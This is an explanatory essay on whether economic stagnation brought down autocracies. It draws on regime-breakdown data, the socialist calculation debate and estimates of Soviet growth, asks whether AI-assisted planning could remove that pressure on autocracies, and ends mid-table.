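# Economic stagnation as a cause of the fall of autocracies, and whether AI could remove it

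## What it means to say that stagnation ended an autocracy

An autocracy is a state whose people cannot remove their rulers through free and fair elections. Between 1983 and 1991, military rule ended in Argentina, Uruguay, Brazil and Chile, and communist rule ended in eastern Europe and the Soviet Union. Nearly all of these governments had gone through years of economic trouble. In the Soviet bloc, growth had slowed under central planning, in which state offices rather than markets decide what factories make. In South America, governments had borrowed heavily abroad and then struggled to repay. Many observers concluded that economic failure had brought these governments down. That argument now matters for artificial intelligence (AI), because if economic failure limits how long repressive governments last, a technology that prevented it might help them last longer.

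### A strong claim and a weak one

The strong claim is that an autocracy that cannot deliver growth will eventually fall, and that those that fell in the 1980s fell for this reason. The weak claim is only that economic failure makes an autocracy more likely to end in any given year.

The strong claim fails as a general rule because too many autocrats have stayed in power through deep recessions. Krishnarajan (2018), in *Economic Crisis and Regime Breakdown*, lists Mobutu Sese Seko in Congo (recession from 1975 to 1983), Omar Bongo in Gabon (1977 to 1988) and Paul Biya in Cameroon (1987 to 1994), among others. Economic failure may still have ended particular governments, but that is a claim about what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe an Argentina that reached 1983 without an economic crisis, so historians have to argue the claim from archives and the order of events.

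Researchers can test the weak form by counting cases. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, which covers more than 2,000 regimes from 1789 to 2016, reports that slow or negative growth predicts a higher likelihood of breakdown. However, Krishnarajan found the wider literature almost evenly split between studies that find economic crises destabilizing and studies that find no robust effect.

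Even a modest yearly effect adds up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an autocracy has a 4 percent chance of ending in an ordinary year and an 8 percent chance in a bad one. The chance that it ends within ten years is then about 34 percent if every year is ordinary (1 − 0.96¹⁰) and about 57 percent if every year is bad (1 − 0.92¹⁰). But in each bad year it is still far more likely to survive than to fall, so a long list of autocracies that survived bad years does not refute the weak claim.

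A regime's risk of falling in any given year also matters. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) covers 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. About 13 percent of military dictatorships ended each year, compared with about 2 percent of monarchies. At a steady 13 percent, three in four military regimes would be gone within ten years, whether or not the economy did badly. The fall of a military government during a bad economic decade is therefore, by itself, rather weak evidence that the economy caused it. The fall of a communist party after more than forty years in power is more surprising, so it needs more explanation.

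### Leaders, regimes and democracy

When people say that an autocracy "fell", they may mean that a leader lost power, that a regime broke down, or that a country became democratic. Geddes and colleagues define a regime by the rules, written or unwritten, that determine which group leaders can come from and who influences the choice of leaders and policy. By this definition, a regime can outlive its leader. After Islamic extremists assassinated Egypt's president Anwar Sadat in 1981, Hosni Mubarak, from the same inner circle, took over under the same rules. In Iran, protests drove out the Shah in 1979 and the regime broke down, but a new autocracy under Muslim clerics replaced it. In Tunisia, after Zine Ben Ali fled in 2011, members of the old elite helped move the country toward democracy.

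Egypt's outcome is the most common of the three. Only about 45 percent of leadership changes in autocracies since the Second World War also ended the regime, and more than half of those regime breakdowns led to another autocracy. Fewer than a quarter of leadership changes led to democracy.

Bulgaria went through all three changes within months. *Distributive Conflict and Regime Change* (Haggard, Kaufman and Teo, 2016), a collection of case histories, describes how reform-minded communists deposed the long-time dictator Todor Zhivkov in November 1989. At that point only the leader had fallen. Mass demonstrations followed, and in talks with the opposition early the next year the communists gave up their party's monopoly of power, which ended the regime. Competitive elections were held in June 1990, and the renamed communist party won them.

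Confusing these outcomes has led researchers to wrong conclusions about the economy's role. The political scientist Adam Przeworski and his coauthors concluded in a book that economic crises do not destabilize dictatorships. As Geddes and colleagues point out, the book treated each unbroken stretch of autocracy as one case. Iran since 1925 is a single case under that method, so the 1979 revolution does not count as the end of a regime. The book showed only that crises do not raise the odds of *democratization*. A crisis can also end a dictatorship that is then replaced by another dictatorship. The famous cases of the 1980s mostly ended in democracy, so they are a poor sample of what usually follows economic failure.

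### Slow decline and sudden crisis

Stagnation means years of low or falling growth. An economic crisis is a steep fall in output, a debt default, a currency collapse or very high inflation. In practice, the difference between the two depends on the measure used.

In an invented country, output per person starts at 100 and rises by only one point a year, reaching 105 in year 5. Then foreign lenders withdraw.

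| Year | Output per person | Growth on the year before | Below its earlier peak? | Compared with the average of the previous five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 105 | +1.0% | no | 3% above |
| 6 | 95 | −9.5% | yes | 8% below |
| 7 | 93 | −2.1% | yes | 9% below |
| 8 | 98 | +5.4% | yes | 2% below |
| 9 | 103 | +5.1% | yes | 4% above |
| 10 | 107 | +3.9% | no | 8% above |

Most studies measure economic crisis by annual growth. By that measure, the crisis in the table lasts two years, and year 7 looks milder than year 6 even though people are poorer. Krishnarajan prefers measures that compare output with more of the past. If a crisis lasts until output regains its old peak (a "slump"), this one lasts four years. If a crisis lasts as long as output is below its recent five-year average, this one lasts three. Both of these measures count year 8 as a crisis year, although it has the highest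 annual growth in the table.

None of these measures detects years 1 to 5. An economy that grows by 1 percent a year may fall behind its rivals and disappoint everyone who was promised more, but it is not in recession. Statistical work on crises can therefore miss Soviet-style stagnation, or detect it only at the end. Krishnarajan provides some indirect evidence that duration matters, finding that long slumps and bouts of high inflation destabilize regimes more than short shocks do, and suggests that discontent takes time to build.

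Stagnation can also turn into a crisis when a government has been covering a weak economy with foreign loans and lenders stop lending. Yegor Gaidar, a former acting prime minister of Russia, described this sequence in a passage that CBS News quoted. Soviet leaders borrowed heavily from 1985 to 1988, while their credit was good. In 1989 the economy stalled completely, and Deutsche Bank and other partners told them to expect no more money from commercial sources.

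### Four channels from economic failure to political end

A bad economy brings down a ruler only if it leads people to stop obeying, stop paying, start marching or change the rules. It can do this in four main ways.

Stagnation may leave the state short of money for soldiers, officials and subsidies. Haggard and colleagues describe how the government of Benin, a Soviet client in West Africa, could no longer pay public salaries or keep the support of its army after a banking crisis in 1988. The Soviet Union ran short of hard currency, money that foreigners accept, which it earned largely by selling oil. In a discussion among Soviet leaders in the Bukovsky Archive's *The Beginning of the End*, an official named Arkhipov complained that Poland was getting 13 million tons of oil at 80 roubles a ton below the world price. That is a subsidy of about a billion roubles, on oil the Soviet Union could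 have sold for hard currency. Gaidar wrote in *The Soviet Collapse* (2007) that the story of the country's end could be told, in simplified form, as a story about grain and oil. The Moscow Times' *Russia Blames Oil Prices, Ignores Real Problems* calls the oil explanation misleading, so the most concrete mechanism is disputed in the most important case.

Business and party elites back an autocrat partly for the benefits they receive, so they may withdraw their support when a crisis reduces those benefits. In Bolivia, business groups as well as unions came to oppose the dictator Luis García Meza, who seized power in 1980 and lost it the next year. In Brazil, leading pro-government politicians defected in 1985 and helped choose a civilian president whom the opposition supported, though only after huge street rallies had shown them that the opposition was gaining.

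Citizens may protest because they do not get the living standards they were promised. In Albania in May 1991, as the economy collapsed, more than 350,000 workers joined a general strike to demand a 50 percent wage increase. Krishnarajan stresses that economic anger becomes a political threat only if people blame the regime. They may instead blame speculators, foreign creditors or a neighboring country.

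Finally, rulers may lose faith in their own system and begin reforms that they cannot control. The standard example is Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, who set out to repair Soviet socialism and ended up presiding over its dissolution. Bryan Caplan argues on the economics website Econlib (2010) that the Soviet Union fell because half-hearted communists had taken over, and that a Stalin in Gorbachev's place would have killed a few million people and stayed in power. If this rival explanation is right, stagnation mattered only to the extent that it made the communists half-hearted.

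It is doubtful that the Gorbachev pattern is general. In *Economic Crisis and Regime Transitions from Within* (2019), Knutsen and Djuve used data on more than 2,000 regimes to study cases in which the people in power changed the regime themselves. Economic crises made such changes more likely. But when Knutsen and Djuve separated liberalizing reforms from other changes, such as "self-coups" in which leaders seize extra powers, they found a systematic link only between crises and the non-liberalizing changes. Rulers in economic trouble seem at least as ready to increase their power as to liberalize.

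The channels also overlap. In Benin, the empty treasury led civil servants and teachers to protest, and the army then refused to support further repression. We probably can't tell from the history which channel ended that regime.

### The main cases

| Year | Country | How the regime ended |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | Argentina | After strikes and a lost war, the army sets up a caretaker government and elections follow |
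| 1985 | Uruguay | The military hands power to civilians |
| 1985 | Brazil | An electoral college picks a civilian president with opposition support |
| 1989 | Eastern Europe | Communist rule gives way in Poland, Hungary, Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria and Romania, in some cases with elections only in 1990 |
| 1990 | Chile | Augusto Pinochet gives up the presidency after losing a referendum in 1988 |
| 1991 | Soviet Union | The republics declare independence and dissolve the union in December |

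The economic explanation fits these cases unevenly. In Argentina, unions turned to mass opposition during the severe crisis of 1981, but the protests that ended the junta came after it had invaded the Falkland Islands and lost to Britain. In Chile, the economy crashed in 1982 and 1983 and huge demonstrations followed, but Pinochet suppressed them and stayed until 1990, when he left under the terms of his own constitution. Krishnarajan lists him among the autocrats who survived a crisis. Whether Chile counts for or against the claim depends on how long after a crisis a ruler's fall can still be attributed to it.

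Economic grievances may not have brought down every autocracy in Eastern Europe. Haggard and colleagues judged that protest over such grievances forced the transitions in Poland and Romania, as in Argentina, Uruguay and Brazil, but they classed those in Hungary and Czechoslovakia as led by elites. They counted Bulgaria as a protest case but marked it as ambiguous, because the demonstrators there cared mostly about politics.

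### Planning, debt and the two questions about AI

The failures of central planning cannot explain all of these cases. In the Soviet Union, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2017), decision-makers lacked the necessary information. But the South American regimes also fell, and they ran market economies. Like much of the Soviet bloc, they had foreign debt. Krishnarajan traces Latin America's "Lost Decade" of the 1980s to capital flight and debt problems that followed the oil shocks of the 1970s.

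AI's effect would be limited, and would depend partly on whether better planning would remove the stagnation. If AI could supply planners with the information they lacked, a Soviet-type economy might grow faster, but an Argentine junta with a market economy and unpayable dollar debts would have gained much less.

The other question is whether growth without citizens' labor would remove the political effect of stagnation. If machines produced most of a country's income and the state controlled the machines, rulers could pay their soldiers and officials even while ordinary people grew poorer. Oil is the nearest precedent. In data on autocracies from 1875 to 2014, Krishnarajan finds that rulers with income from natural resources were less likely to lose office by force in an economic crisis. They had steady revenue, more means of repression and easier access to foreign credit. Such income most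 directly relieves the shortage of money. Whether it would also keep elites loyal, keep citizens at home or preserve the rulers' own belief in the system is much less clear.

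## Theory: why planners and dictators lack the information they need

Central planners have to decide what every factory should make and which materials it should get. Economists have argued since 1920 about whether anyone could make these decisions well. The argument matters for AI because computers can remove some of the obstacles they described, but not others. Dictators have a further information problem because frightened people do not tell a ruler what they think, and Soviet leaders faced both this problem and the planning one.

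### Mises on prices for machines and materials

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises started the debate with *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920). He accepted that a socialist state could use money, that citizens could trade their rations, and that planners might know exactly which consumer goods people wanted most. The difficulty lay in capital goods, the machines and materials used to make other goods. If the state owns all of them, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no market prices. Without those prices, planners cannot compare the costs of different production methods, a difficulty known as the calculation problem.

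His main example was a new railroad. It would make some transport cheaper, but building it would use up labor, iron, coal and machinery. A private company can value both the savings and the resources used in money, then subtract. A planner without prices can list both in physical quantities but has no common unit for comparing them. Boettke, Candela and Truitt (2024), in *The Socialist Calculation Debate*, add that even if platinum made technically better rails than steel, relative prices would keep builders from using it.

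Some socialists proposed counting hours of labor instead of money. Mises answered with an example of two goods that each take ten hours to make. The first needs eight hours of direct work and two units of a raw material, and the second needs nine hours and one unit. Each unit of the material takes an hour to extract, so counting hours gives both goods the same value. But the first uses twice as much of the material, which matters if the material is scarce.

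Mises allowed for some exceptions. An economy in which nothing ever changed could keep copying the pattern left by an earlier market. State firms surrounded by private ones could also manage, because they could use market prices and copy the private firms' improvements. By the same reasoning, Soviet planners could learn something from prices abroad. Mises's conclusion that socialism abolishes rational economic life therefore looks too strong, and the Soviet planned economy did function for about six decades. A more defensible claim is that planners without market prices waste more than they need to and cannot easily tell where the waste is.

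### Lange, Lerner and trial and error

Economists already knew they could describe all of an economy's prices as the solution to a set of simultaneous equations. The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto counted 70,699 equations for an economy of only 100 people and 700 goods. There is one for each person's holding of each good (70,000) and one for each price except that of the good in which the others are priced (699). Pareto concluded that people could find the solution only by watching what the market did (quoted in Hayek 1940, *Socialist Calculation III*).

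Oskar Lange, a Polish economist, and Abba Lerner replied that a planning board could find the right prices without solving any equations. In Lange's scheme, consumers spend their money as they like and workers choose their jobs. The board publishes a list of prices for all means of production except labor. Managers must treat these prices as fixed, produce at the lowest possible average cost, and expand output until one more unit would cost as much to make as it sells for. The board then raises the price of whatever runs short and lowers the price of whatever piles up.

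Suppose that factories order 100 − 2p tonnes of steel at price p, and steel mills supply 3p tonnes. At a price of 10, factories order 80 tonnes and the mills supply 30, which leaves a shortage of 50. If the board raises the price by 1 for every 10 tonnes of shortage, the price rises to 15, then 17.5, then 18.75, and approaches 20, where orders and supply are both 60. The board doesn't need to know either formula. But if it raises the price by 1 for every 2 tonnes of shortage, the price jumps to 35, the mills have 75 tonnes left over, and the next correction would push the price below zero. In *The Computer and the Market* (1967), Lange acknowledged that he had assumed "without question" that the process would settle down.

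Many economists of the 1930s thought that Lange had won the debate. According to Boettke and colleagues, the socialist economist Robert Heilbroner, who was a student at the time, recalled that view in 1990 and conceded that Mises had been right. But the Soviet failures do not directly test Lange's scheme, because no government ever adopted it and Soviet planners mainly allocated goods by quantity.

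Friedrich Hayek, another Austrian economist, made better objections. He agreed that trial and error would be fairly reasonable if conditions stayed nearly constant. But they change daily, and a board can act only after managers have reported a change, officials have checked the reports and everyone has received the new prices. The board would also have to set one price for a whole class of goods, ignoring differences in place and quality. And many capital goods, such as ships, buildings and special machines, are one-off orders, so no unsold stock builds up to show that the price is too high.

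Hayek also argued that managers can't simply look up costs, because someone has to discover the cheapest method and discover it again when conditions change. In a market, a newcomer who thinks there is a cheaper way can undercut existing producers and either profit or go bankrupt. If the board fixes prices, the newcomer has to convince the board first. To judge its managers, the board would have to work out what they could have done as well as what they did, which means repeating all their calculations.

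### Hayek on scattered knowledge

Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) developed these objections into a general argument, now called the knowledge problem. Nobody has all the relevant facts about resources, methods and wants. They exist as scattered and sometimes contradictory pieces in the minds of many people. If one person had them all, finding the best use of resources would be a matter of logic.

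Hayek was thinking mainly of knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", rather than scientific knowledge, which experts can collect. A shipper, for example, knows which cargo vessels are about to sail half empty, and a foreman knows that a machine stands idle or that a worker has an unused skill. Such facts may be out of date within days. A central office cannot learn them from statistics, because compiling statistics means lumping together things that differ in location and quality, and the decision may depend on those differences. So Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" has to decide.

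That person also needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and in a market, prices provide that information. If a tin mine closes, or someone finds a valuable new use for tin, the price of tin goes up. Thousands of firms then use less tin or switch to substitutes, though hardly any of them know, or need to know, what happened.

Later economists made this point about economy of information precise. *How Much Information Do Markets Require?* (Truth on the Market, 2023) explains that Mount and Reiter proved in 1974 that no system can reach efficient outcomes with less information than competitive markets use, and that Jordan proved in 1982 that every other system needs more. These theorems show that a planner would have to move more information to get equally good results, not that central planning is impossible. That is a weaker objection when sending and storing information is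 easy. The theorems also apply to idealized competitive markets. Lange pointed out that real markets overshoot and go through business cycles, and that today's prices are a poor guide to investments that will change future prices.

### Why more computing power may not be enough

In *The Computer and the Market*, published after his death, Lange argued that technology had settled the matter. He proposed solving the equations on an electronic computer, which he said would take less than a second. He called the market a pre-electronic computing device, but granted that some economic processes were too complex for any computer and that markets for consumer goods should remain.

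Lange was largely right about the arithmetic. Solving 70,699 linear equations by the textbook method takes roughly 240 trillion arithmetic operations, which a good modern workstation can do in minutes. Pareto's equations are not all linear, and a real economy has vastly more of them, but his small example is now feasible to solve.

Boettke and Candela, modern followers of Mises and Hayek, reply that Lange mistook a knowledge problem for a computational one (quoted in Conversable Economist's *Will AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible*, 2023). In *On the feasibility of technosocialism* (2023), they argue that advances in computing cannot replace the discovery that competition brings about.

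Kirzner explains discovery most clearly in *The Economic Calculation Debate*, where he separates three things that prices do. They reflect scarcity, pass on information that somebody already has, and give people a reason to look for information that nobody has yet. If the same cloth sells for 10 in one town and 15 in another, a trader who notices can profit. Until someone notices, the opportunity is in nobody's records, so a computer that received every record in the country would not receive it. The computer might still find the gap by comparing the two prices, if there were prices to compare.

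Lynne Kiesling argues in Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation* that the cost of something is the value of the best alternative that somebody gives up for it, which depends on personal judgment. People turn these judgments into data when they buy, sell or invest, so a planner who abolishes the market for machines also abolishes the source of data about what machines are worth.

Mises was not this explicit in 1920. Kirzner admits that a reader of the original essay could easily think Mises admired markets because their prices are roughly correct. He says the Austrians worked out the idea of discovery while arguing with Lange. Don Lavoie, a historian of the debate, thought the idea was there from the start. If Kirzner is right, Lange's answer to the 1920 essay, a method for finding correct prices, was reasonable, even if it does not answer the later argument.

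Supporters of planning think computers are relevant to the debate. Cottrell and Cockshott (1993), in *Calculation, Complexity And Planning*, reassess it in light of later computing technology, and Dapprich and Greenwood, in *Cybersocialism and the Socialist Calculation Debate*, argue that technological advances have important implications for whether planning is feasible. The Austrian argument is probably strongest for new products and methods, where no past data exist. It is weaker for electricity or cement, where next year's needs look much like last year's. But even a cement planner depends on the cement works to report accurately. Cockshott and Cottrell acknowledged this, writing that besides the right hardware and software, planners need incentives that make it "in people's interest to supply accurate information" (quoted in P2P Foundation's *Problem with Technosocialism*).

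### An exact plan from a false report

A small example shows how much damage one bad report can do. An input-output table lists how much of each good is used up in making one unit of every other good. Take an economy with two goods:

| | To make one unit of good 1 | To make one unit of good 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Good 1 used up | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Good 2 used up | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Consumers are to get 60 units of good 1 and 30 of good 2. Total output has to cover both the consumers and the factories, so the planner solves two equations:

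x₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 60

x₂ = 0.4x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 30

In matrix form this is x = Ax + d, where A is the table and d is what consumers get. The solution is 105 units of good 1 and 80 of good 2. The second line holds because sector 1 uses 42 units of good 2, sector 2 uses 8, and consumers get the remaining 30.

Now suppose the managers of sector 1 say they need 0.5 units of good 2 per unit of output, when they really need 0.4. The planner solves the new equations just as exactly and gets about 110.5 and 94.7. The economy has to make 5.5 more units of good 1 and 14.7 more of good 2, but consumers get nothing extra. About 11 units of good 2 end up in sector 1's storerooms, and the rest of the extra output is used to produce that surplus.

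If sector 2 cannot make more than 80 units, the false report directly reduces what consumers get. A planner who still wants to give them 60 units of good 1 will assign 52.5 units of good 2 to sector 1 and 8 to sector 2, which leaves only 19.5 for consumers. That is over a third less than they would get if the report were accurate.

A planner can also use this table to calculate costs, which Mises said planners could not do. Suppose each unit of either good also takes one hour of direct labor, and labor is the only scarce resource. A unit of good 1 then takes 2.17 hours and a unit of good 2 takes 1.83, counting the labor in the materials and in the materials for those materials. An engineer proposes a new way of making good 1 that reduces the good 2 needed to 0.2 units but raises direct labor to 1.4 hours. The new method would take 2.20 hours in total, so the planner correctly keeps the old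 one. With the false report, the planner calculates 2.46 hours for the old method and 2.28 for the new one, and switches to the worse method.

A computer can calculate costs without market prices for capital goods if it has accurate figures for every production method and every scarce resource. The calculation can include land, ore and machines as well as labor, which would answer Mises's objection to counting only hours of labor. But the calculated costs are only as accurate as the reports they are based on, and a faster computer doesn't correct false reports.

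### Why managers misreport

Managers have good reasons to exaggerate what they need. If deliveries often come late, they may miss their target without a stock of spare parts. They also have reasons to hide how much they can produce, because planners tend to base next year's target on this year's output. Economists call this the ratchet effect, because the target goes up easily and rarely comes down.

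In the invented case below, a manager gets a bonus of 100 for meeting the target, plus 5 for every unit above it, and no bonus for missing it. The plant can make 120 units in one lucky year and 110 in each of the next three. One manager always produces as much as possible, while another always beats the target by one unit.

| Year | Plant could make | Full effort: target | Output | Bonus | Holding back: target | Output | Bonus |
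|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 100 | 120 | 200 | 100 | 101 | 105 |
| 2 | 110 | 120 | 110 | 0 | 101 | 102 | 105 |
| 3 | 110 | 120 | 110 | 0 | 102 | 103 | 105 |
| 4 | 110 | 120 | 110 | 0 | 103 | 104 | 105 |
| Total | 450 | | 450 | 200 | | 410 | 420 |

The manager earns more than twice as much in bonuses by holding back. The state loses 40 units of output and never learns what the plant can do. It could avoid this by promising to leave the target at 100 for all four years, but once planners have seen the plant make 120 units, they will be tempted to demand 120. Managers expect this, so they do not believe the promise.

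A similar lack of credibility makes managers careless about costs. The Hungarian economist János Kornai used the term "soft budget constraint" for a firm's expectation that the state will cover its losses. *Authoritarian Institutions* (Egorov and Sonin, 2024) describes this as a failure of commitment, because a socialist government cannot credibly threaten to let a firm fail.

Suppose a project costs 100 and has a 40 percent chance of earning 150, and otherwise earns nothing. It earns 60 on average, so a firm spending its own money turns it down. If the state covers losses, the firm gains 50 when the project works and loses nothing when it fails, so the manager applies for the money and describes the prospects as excellent.

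The state may have sensible reasons to pay each time. Suppose a firm has spent 100 on a plant that will be worth only 50, and needs another 30 to finish it. The 100 is gone either way, so spending 30 to get 50 is better than abandoning the site. But managers who know the state will pay to finish their projects have little to fear from starting bad ones.

Soviet accounting rules could make the problem worse by rewarding waste. Yuri Maltsev, a former Soviet economist, wrote in a 1990 foreword to Mises's essay that planners set a firm's profit as a percentage of its costs. At a rate of 10 percent, a firm that spent 100 rubles would earn a profit of 10, and wasting another 50 would raise its profit to 15.

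### How covered losses lead to shortage

Kornai used the soft budget constraint to explain why socialist economies were short of goods year after year, and not only after bad harvests or planning mistakes. A firm that has to cover its own losses stops buying steel when the steel costs more than it is worth to the firm. If the state covers the losses, the price hardly matters, and the firm asks for as much steel as it could use. Its managers also want to expand, since a bigger firm gives them more influence and the state carries the risk. When every firm behaves like this, total demand has almost no upper limit, and firms run out of materials and workers before they run out of money.

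Shortages then get worse because firms that cannot count on deliveries stockpile whatever they can get, which leaves less for everyone else and gives other firms more reason to stockpile. Quality also suffers, because sellers do not have to please buyers who will take anything. A factory that cannot get the right part uses a worse one, and its own customers receive a worse product.

This also undermines Lange's trial and error, which works only if buyers order less when the price goes up. In the earlier steel example, the factories might order 100 tonnes at any price because the state pays their losses. If the mills can make at most 60 tonnes, the shortage stays at 40 tonnes however much the board raises the price.

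Maltsev reported that, by official Soviet statistics, 234 of 277 basic consumer goods were missing from the state distribution system. This fits Kornai's account but does not confirm it. Households had to live within their incomes, so their own budgets were not soft. Kornai can attribute their shortages to firms that took materials away from consumer goods, but shops also run out when the state sets prices too low. Both probably contributed, and raising shop prices would have fixed only the underpricing.

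### What repression hides from the ruler

Rulers need to know who opposes them, but fear makes that hard to find out. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma. Repression discourages people from criticizing the ruler, but also from showing discontent. Rulers then learn very little from applause, and more repression may leave them less secure.

*Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examines this argument with a formal model. In the model, heavy repression hides the ruler's popularity from both the ruler and the opposition. The ruler must then risk either mobilizing the police and army needlessly or holding them back when the danger is real.

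An example with invented numbers illustrates how much a ruler loses from this ignorance. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of a dangerous uprising, mobilizing costs 10 and always works, and losing power is equivalent to a loss of 100. Doing nothing means an average loss of 20, so the ruler mobilizes every time and spends 10. A ruler who knew when the danger was real would mobilize only then and spend 2 on average, saving 8 of the 10 now spent on security.

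Gehlbach and colleagues find that semicompetitive elections, which the ruler manipulates but which still reveal some discontent in a controlled way, can make the dilemma less severe. In the model, the better information can allow the ruler to repress more. This changes what Wintrobe's argument implies, because the dilemma does not reliably push dictators toward openness, and a ruler who finds a safe way to measure discontent may become harsher.

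Rulers also depend on what their own officials tell them. Egorov and Sonin write that dictators end up, almost as a rule, in an "informational vacuum", surrounded by people who are loyal but incompetent. In their model of how this happens, repression makes a dictator safer for now but raises the stakes, because a ruler who has jailed or killed opponents can expect much worse than retirement after losing power. The higher the stakes, the more the dictator values loyalty over competence, and the more likely a disastrous decision becomes.

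A simplified version, again with invented numbers, shows why this choice can be rational. A competent adviser gets a decision right 90 percent of the time but has a 10 percent chance of helping to overthrow the ruler. A loyal adviser is right 60 percent of the time and has a 1 percent chance of treachery. A right decision is worth 10. If the ruler values keeping power at 20, the competent adviser is worth 7 to the ruler (9 − 2) and the loyal one 5.8 (6 − 0.2). If the ruler values keeping power at 100, the competent adviser is worth −1 (9 − 10) and the loyal one 5 (6 − 1), so the ruler picks the loyal one, knowing that the advice will be worse.

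In a planned economy, this political problem adds to the economic one. A factory manager who says a target is impossible may look disloyal, and an official who passes the message on takes the same risk. Leaders may therefore be among the last to learn how badly the economy is doing.

### Which of these problems a computer could solve

| Problem | Kind | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the equations of a plan | Computational | Faster computers and better methods |
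| Comparing production methods without market prices | Computational if planners have true data on all methods and scarce resources, otherwise knowledge | Calculated prices based on good data |
| Local, changing or undiscovered facts | Knowledge | Leaving decisions to people on the spot, or recording far more of what they know and do |
| Padded requests, hidden capacity and covered losses | Incentives | Independent checks, and targets and budgets that the state will not revise |
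| Hidden discontent and incompetent advisers | Politics | Less fear, or sources of information that do not depend on people speaking honestly |

AI could clearly help with the equations. It might also help with knowledge and incentives if sensors and payment records let planners see what a factory uses without asking its managers. In the two-good economy, a meter on sector 1's deliveries and storerooms would expose the false 0.5. But meters would not make the state close a factory that loses money, which would mean dismissing workers and offending the officials who protect it.

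## The Soviet bloc: growth records, archives and the debt crisis of the 1980s

Theory suggests that a planned economy will waste resources and be slow to find better methods, but it does not predict how much output will be lost or how many years a government can survive the loss. The Soviet Union has the longest record of central planning, but economists have never agreed on how fast its economy grew.

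### Three estimates of Soviet growth

Harrison (2002), in *Economic Growth and Slowdown*, compares the official Soviet growth rates with two alternative estimates. One is by Grigorii Khanin, one of the first Soviet economists to criticize the official statistics publicly. The other is by the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), which rebuilt the Soviet national accounts using the economist Abram Bergson's methods.

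| Period | Official growth, % a year | Khanin | CIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–60 | 10.2 | 7.2 | 5.2 |
| 1960–65 | 6.5 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| 1965–70 | 7.7 | 4.1 | 4.9 |
| 1970–75 | 5.7 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| 1975–80 | 4.2 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| 1980–85 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| 1985–87 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.7 |

Output in 1987 was almost eleven times its 1950 level at the official growth rates, but about four times at Khanin's rates or the CIA's.

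The CIA's series included services that the other two left out, but prices caused a more serious distortion. Soviet industry made too many products for planners to count each one, so they set most targets as a total value at official prices. A tractor factory that had to raise its output by 10 percent could make the same number of tractors, announce a "new" model and persuade officials to price it 10 percent higher. The statistics would then show 10 percent growth, although real output had not grown.

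The CIA tried to value goods at what they cost to make, by subtracting sales taxes and adding subsidies. Critics objected that its figures were too high because the agency still relied on Soviet reports and counted goods regardless of how useful they were. But Khanin, one of the harshest critics, arrived at about the same total growth as the CIA, with more of it in the 1950s and less after 1975. Estimates of the economy's size differed far more, putting Soviet income per person in the 1980s anywhere from 12 to 57 percent of the American level.

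All three series show a slowdown, but they differ on how close it came to stagnation. Growth of 3.5 percent a year, the official figure for the early 1980s, would have been reasonably good. At Khanin's 0.6 percent, output per person was hardly growing. The CIA's figures, which Harrison trusts most, fall in between. In 1991 a review committee found that the CIA's public reports since 1975 had regularly shown Soviet growth declining, so Western governments had fair warning of the trend.

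### When the Soviet Union stopped catching up

Output per person gives a clearer date for the change. In a series that Harrison takes from the economist Angus Maddison, Soviet output per person grew by 3.5 percent a year from 1964 to 1973 and by 0.9 percent a year over the next nine years. It rose from 20 percent of the American level in 1929 to 36 percent in 1973, then fell to 32 percent by 1989. It also fell from 49 percent of the level in twelve western European countries in 1973 to 41 percent in 1989. Growth in consumption per person slowed too, from 4.1 percent a year between 1964 and 1973 to 0.6 percent a year between 1982 and 1987.

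Soviet growth would have slowed somewhat under any system. *Trends in Soviet labour productivity, 1928–85* (Harrison, 1998) attributes the fast growth of the 1950s to recovery from the Second World War, and the slower growth of the 1960s to the end of that recovery. The end of the recovery does not explain the sharper slowdown after 1973. Western economies also slowed then, but much less.

The Soviet economy grew slowly despite heavy investment. From 1973 to 1987 the government put 39 percent of the country's output into investment, and output per person grew by 1 percent a year. Japan invested 34 percent, and its output per person grew by 2.7 percent a year. Seven other East Asian market economies invested 25 percent on average and grew by 5.1 percent.

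### Why so much investment bought so little growth

*The Soviet Economic Decline* (Easterly and Fischer, 1995) made this kind of comparison across the world. It used a regression to estimate how much growth countries usually get from a given amount of investment and education, then measured how far each country fell short. On this measure, Soviet growth from 1960 to 1989 was the worst in the world, and it got worse over time. Harrison notes that the ranking already allows for the greater variation in growth among small, poor countries, which makes them more likely to have extreme results. Military spending accounted for only a modest part of the Soviet shortfall.

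Easterly and Fischer's explanation was that Soviet industry found it unusually hard to replace workers with machines. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. It is high if a factory with more machines can manage with fewer workers, and low if every machine needs its own operator. A common formula for output is

Y = A[aKʳ + (1 − a)Lʳ]^(1/r)

where K is capital, L is labor, A is the level of technology and a is the weight on capital. The elasticity is 1/(1 − r). As r approaches zero, the elasticity approaches 1 and the formula becomes the simpler Y = AKᵃL¹⁻ᵃ.

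The table below applies the formula to an invented economy that keeps adding capital while labor and technology stay the same (a is 0.5).

| Capital | Output if the elasticity is 1 | Output if the elasticity is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 141 | 130 |
| 4 | 200 | 147 |
| 8 | 283 | 154 |

With an elasticity of 1, every doubling of capital raises output by 41 percent. With an elasticity of 0.4, the first doubling adds 30 percent, the second 13 percent and the third 5 percent, and output can never pass 159 percent of its starting level. A country with the lower elasticity has to invest more and more to keep growing. The Soviet Union was also running out of rural workers to move into factories, so it depended increasingly on new capital.

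*Life cycle of the centrally planned economy* (Popov, 2006) reprints Easterly and Fischer's growth rates. Productivity here means the growth left over after accounting for extra capital and labor, a rough measure of technical progress.

| Period | Output per worker, % a year | Capital per worker | Productivity if the elasticity is 1 | Productivity if the elasticity is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
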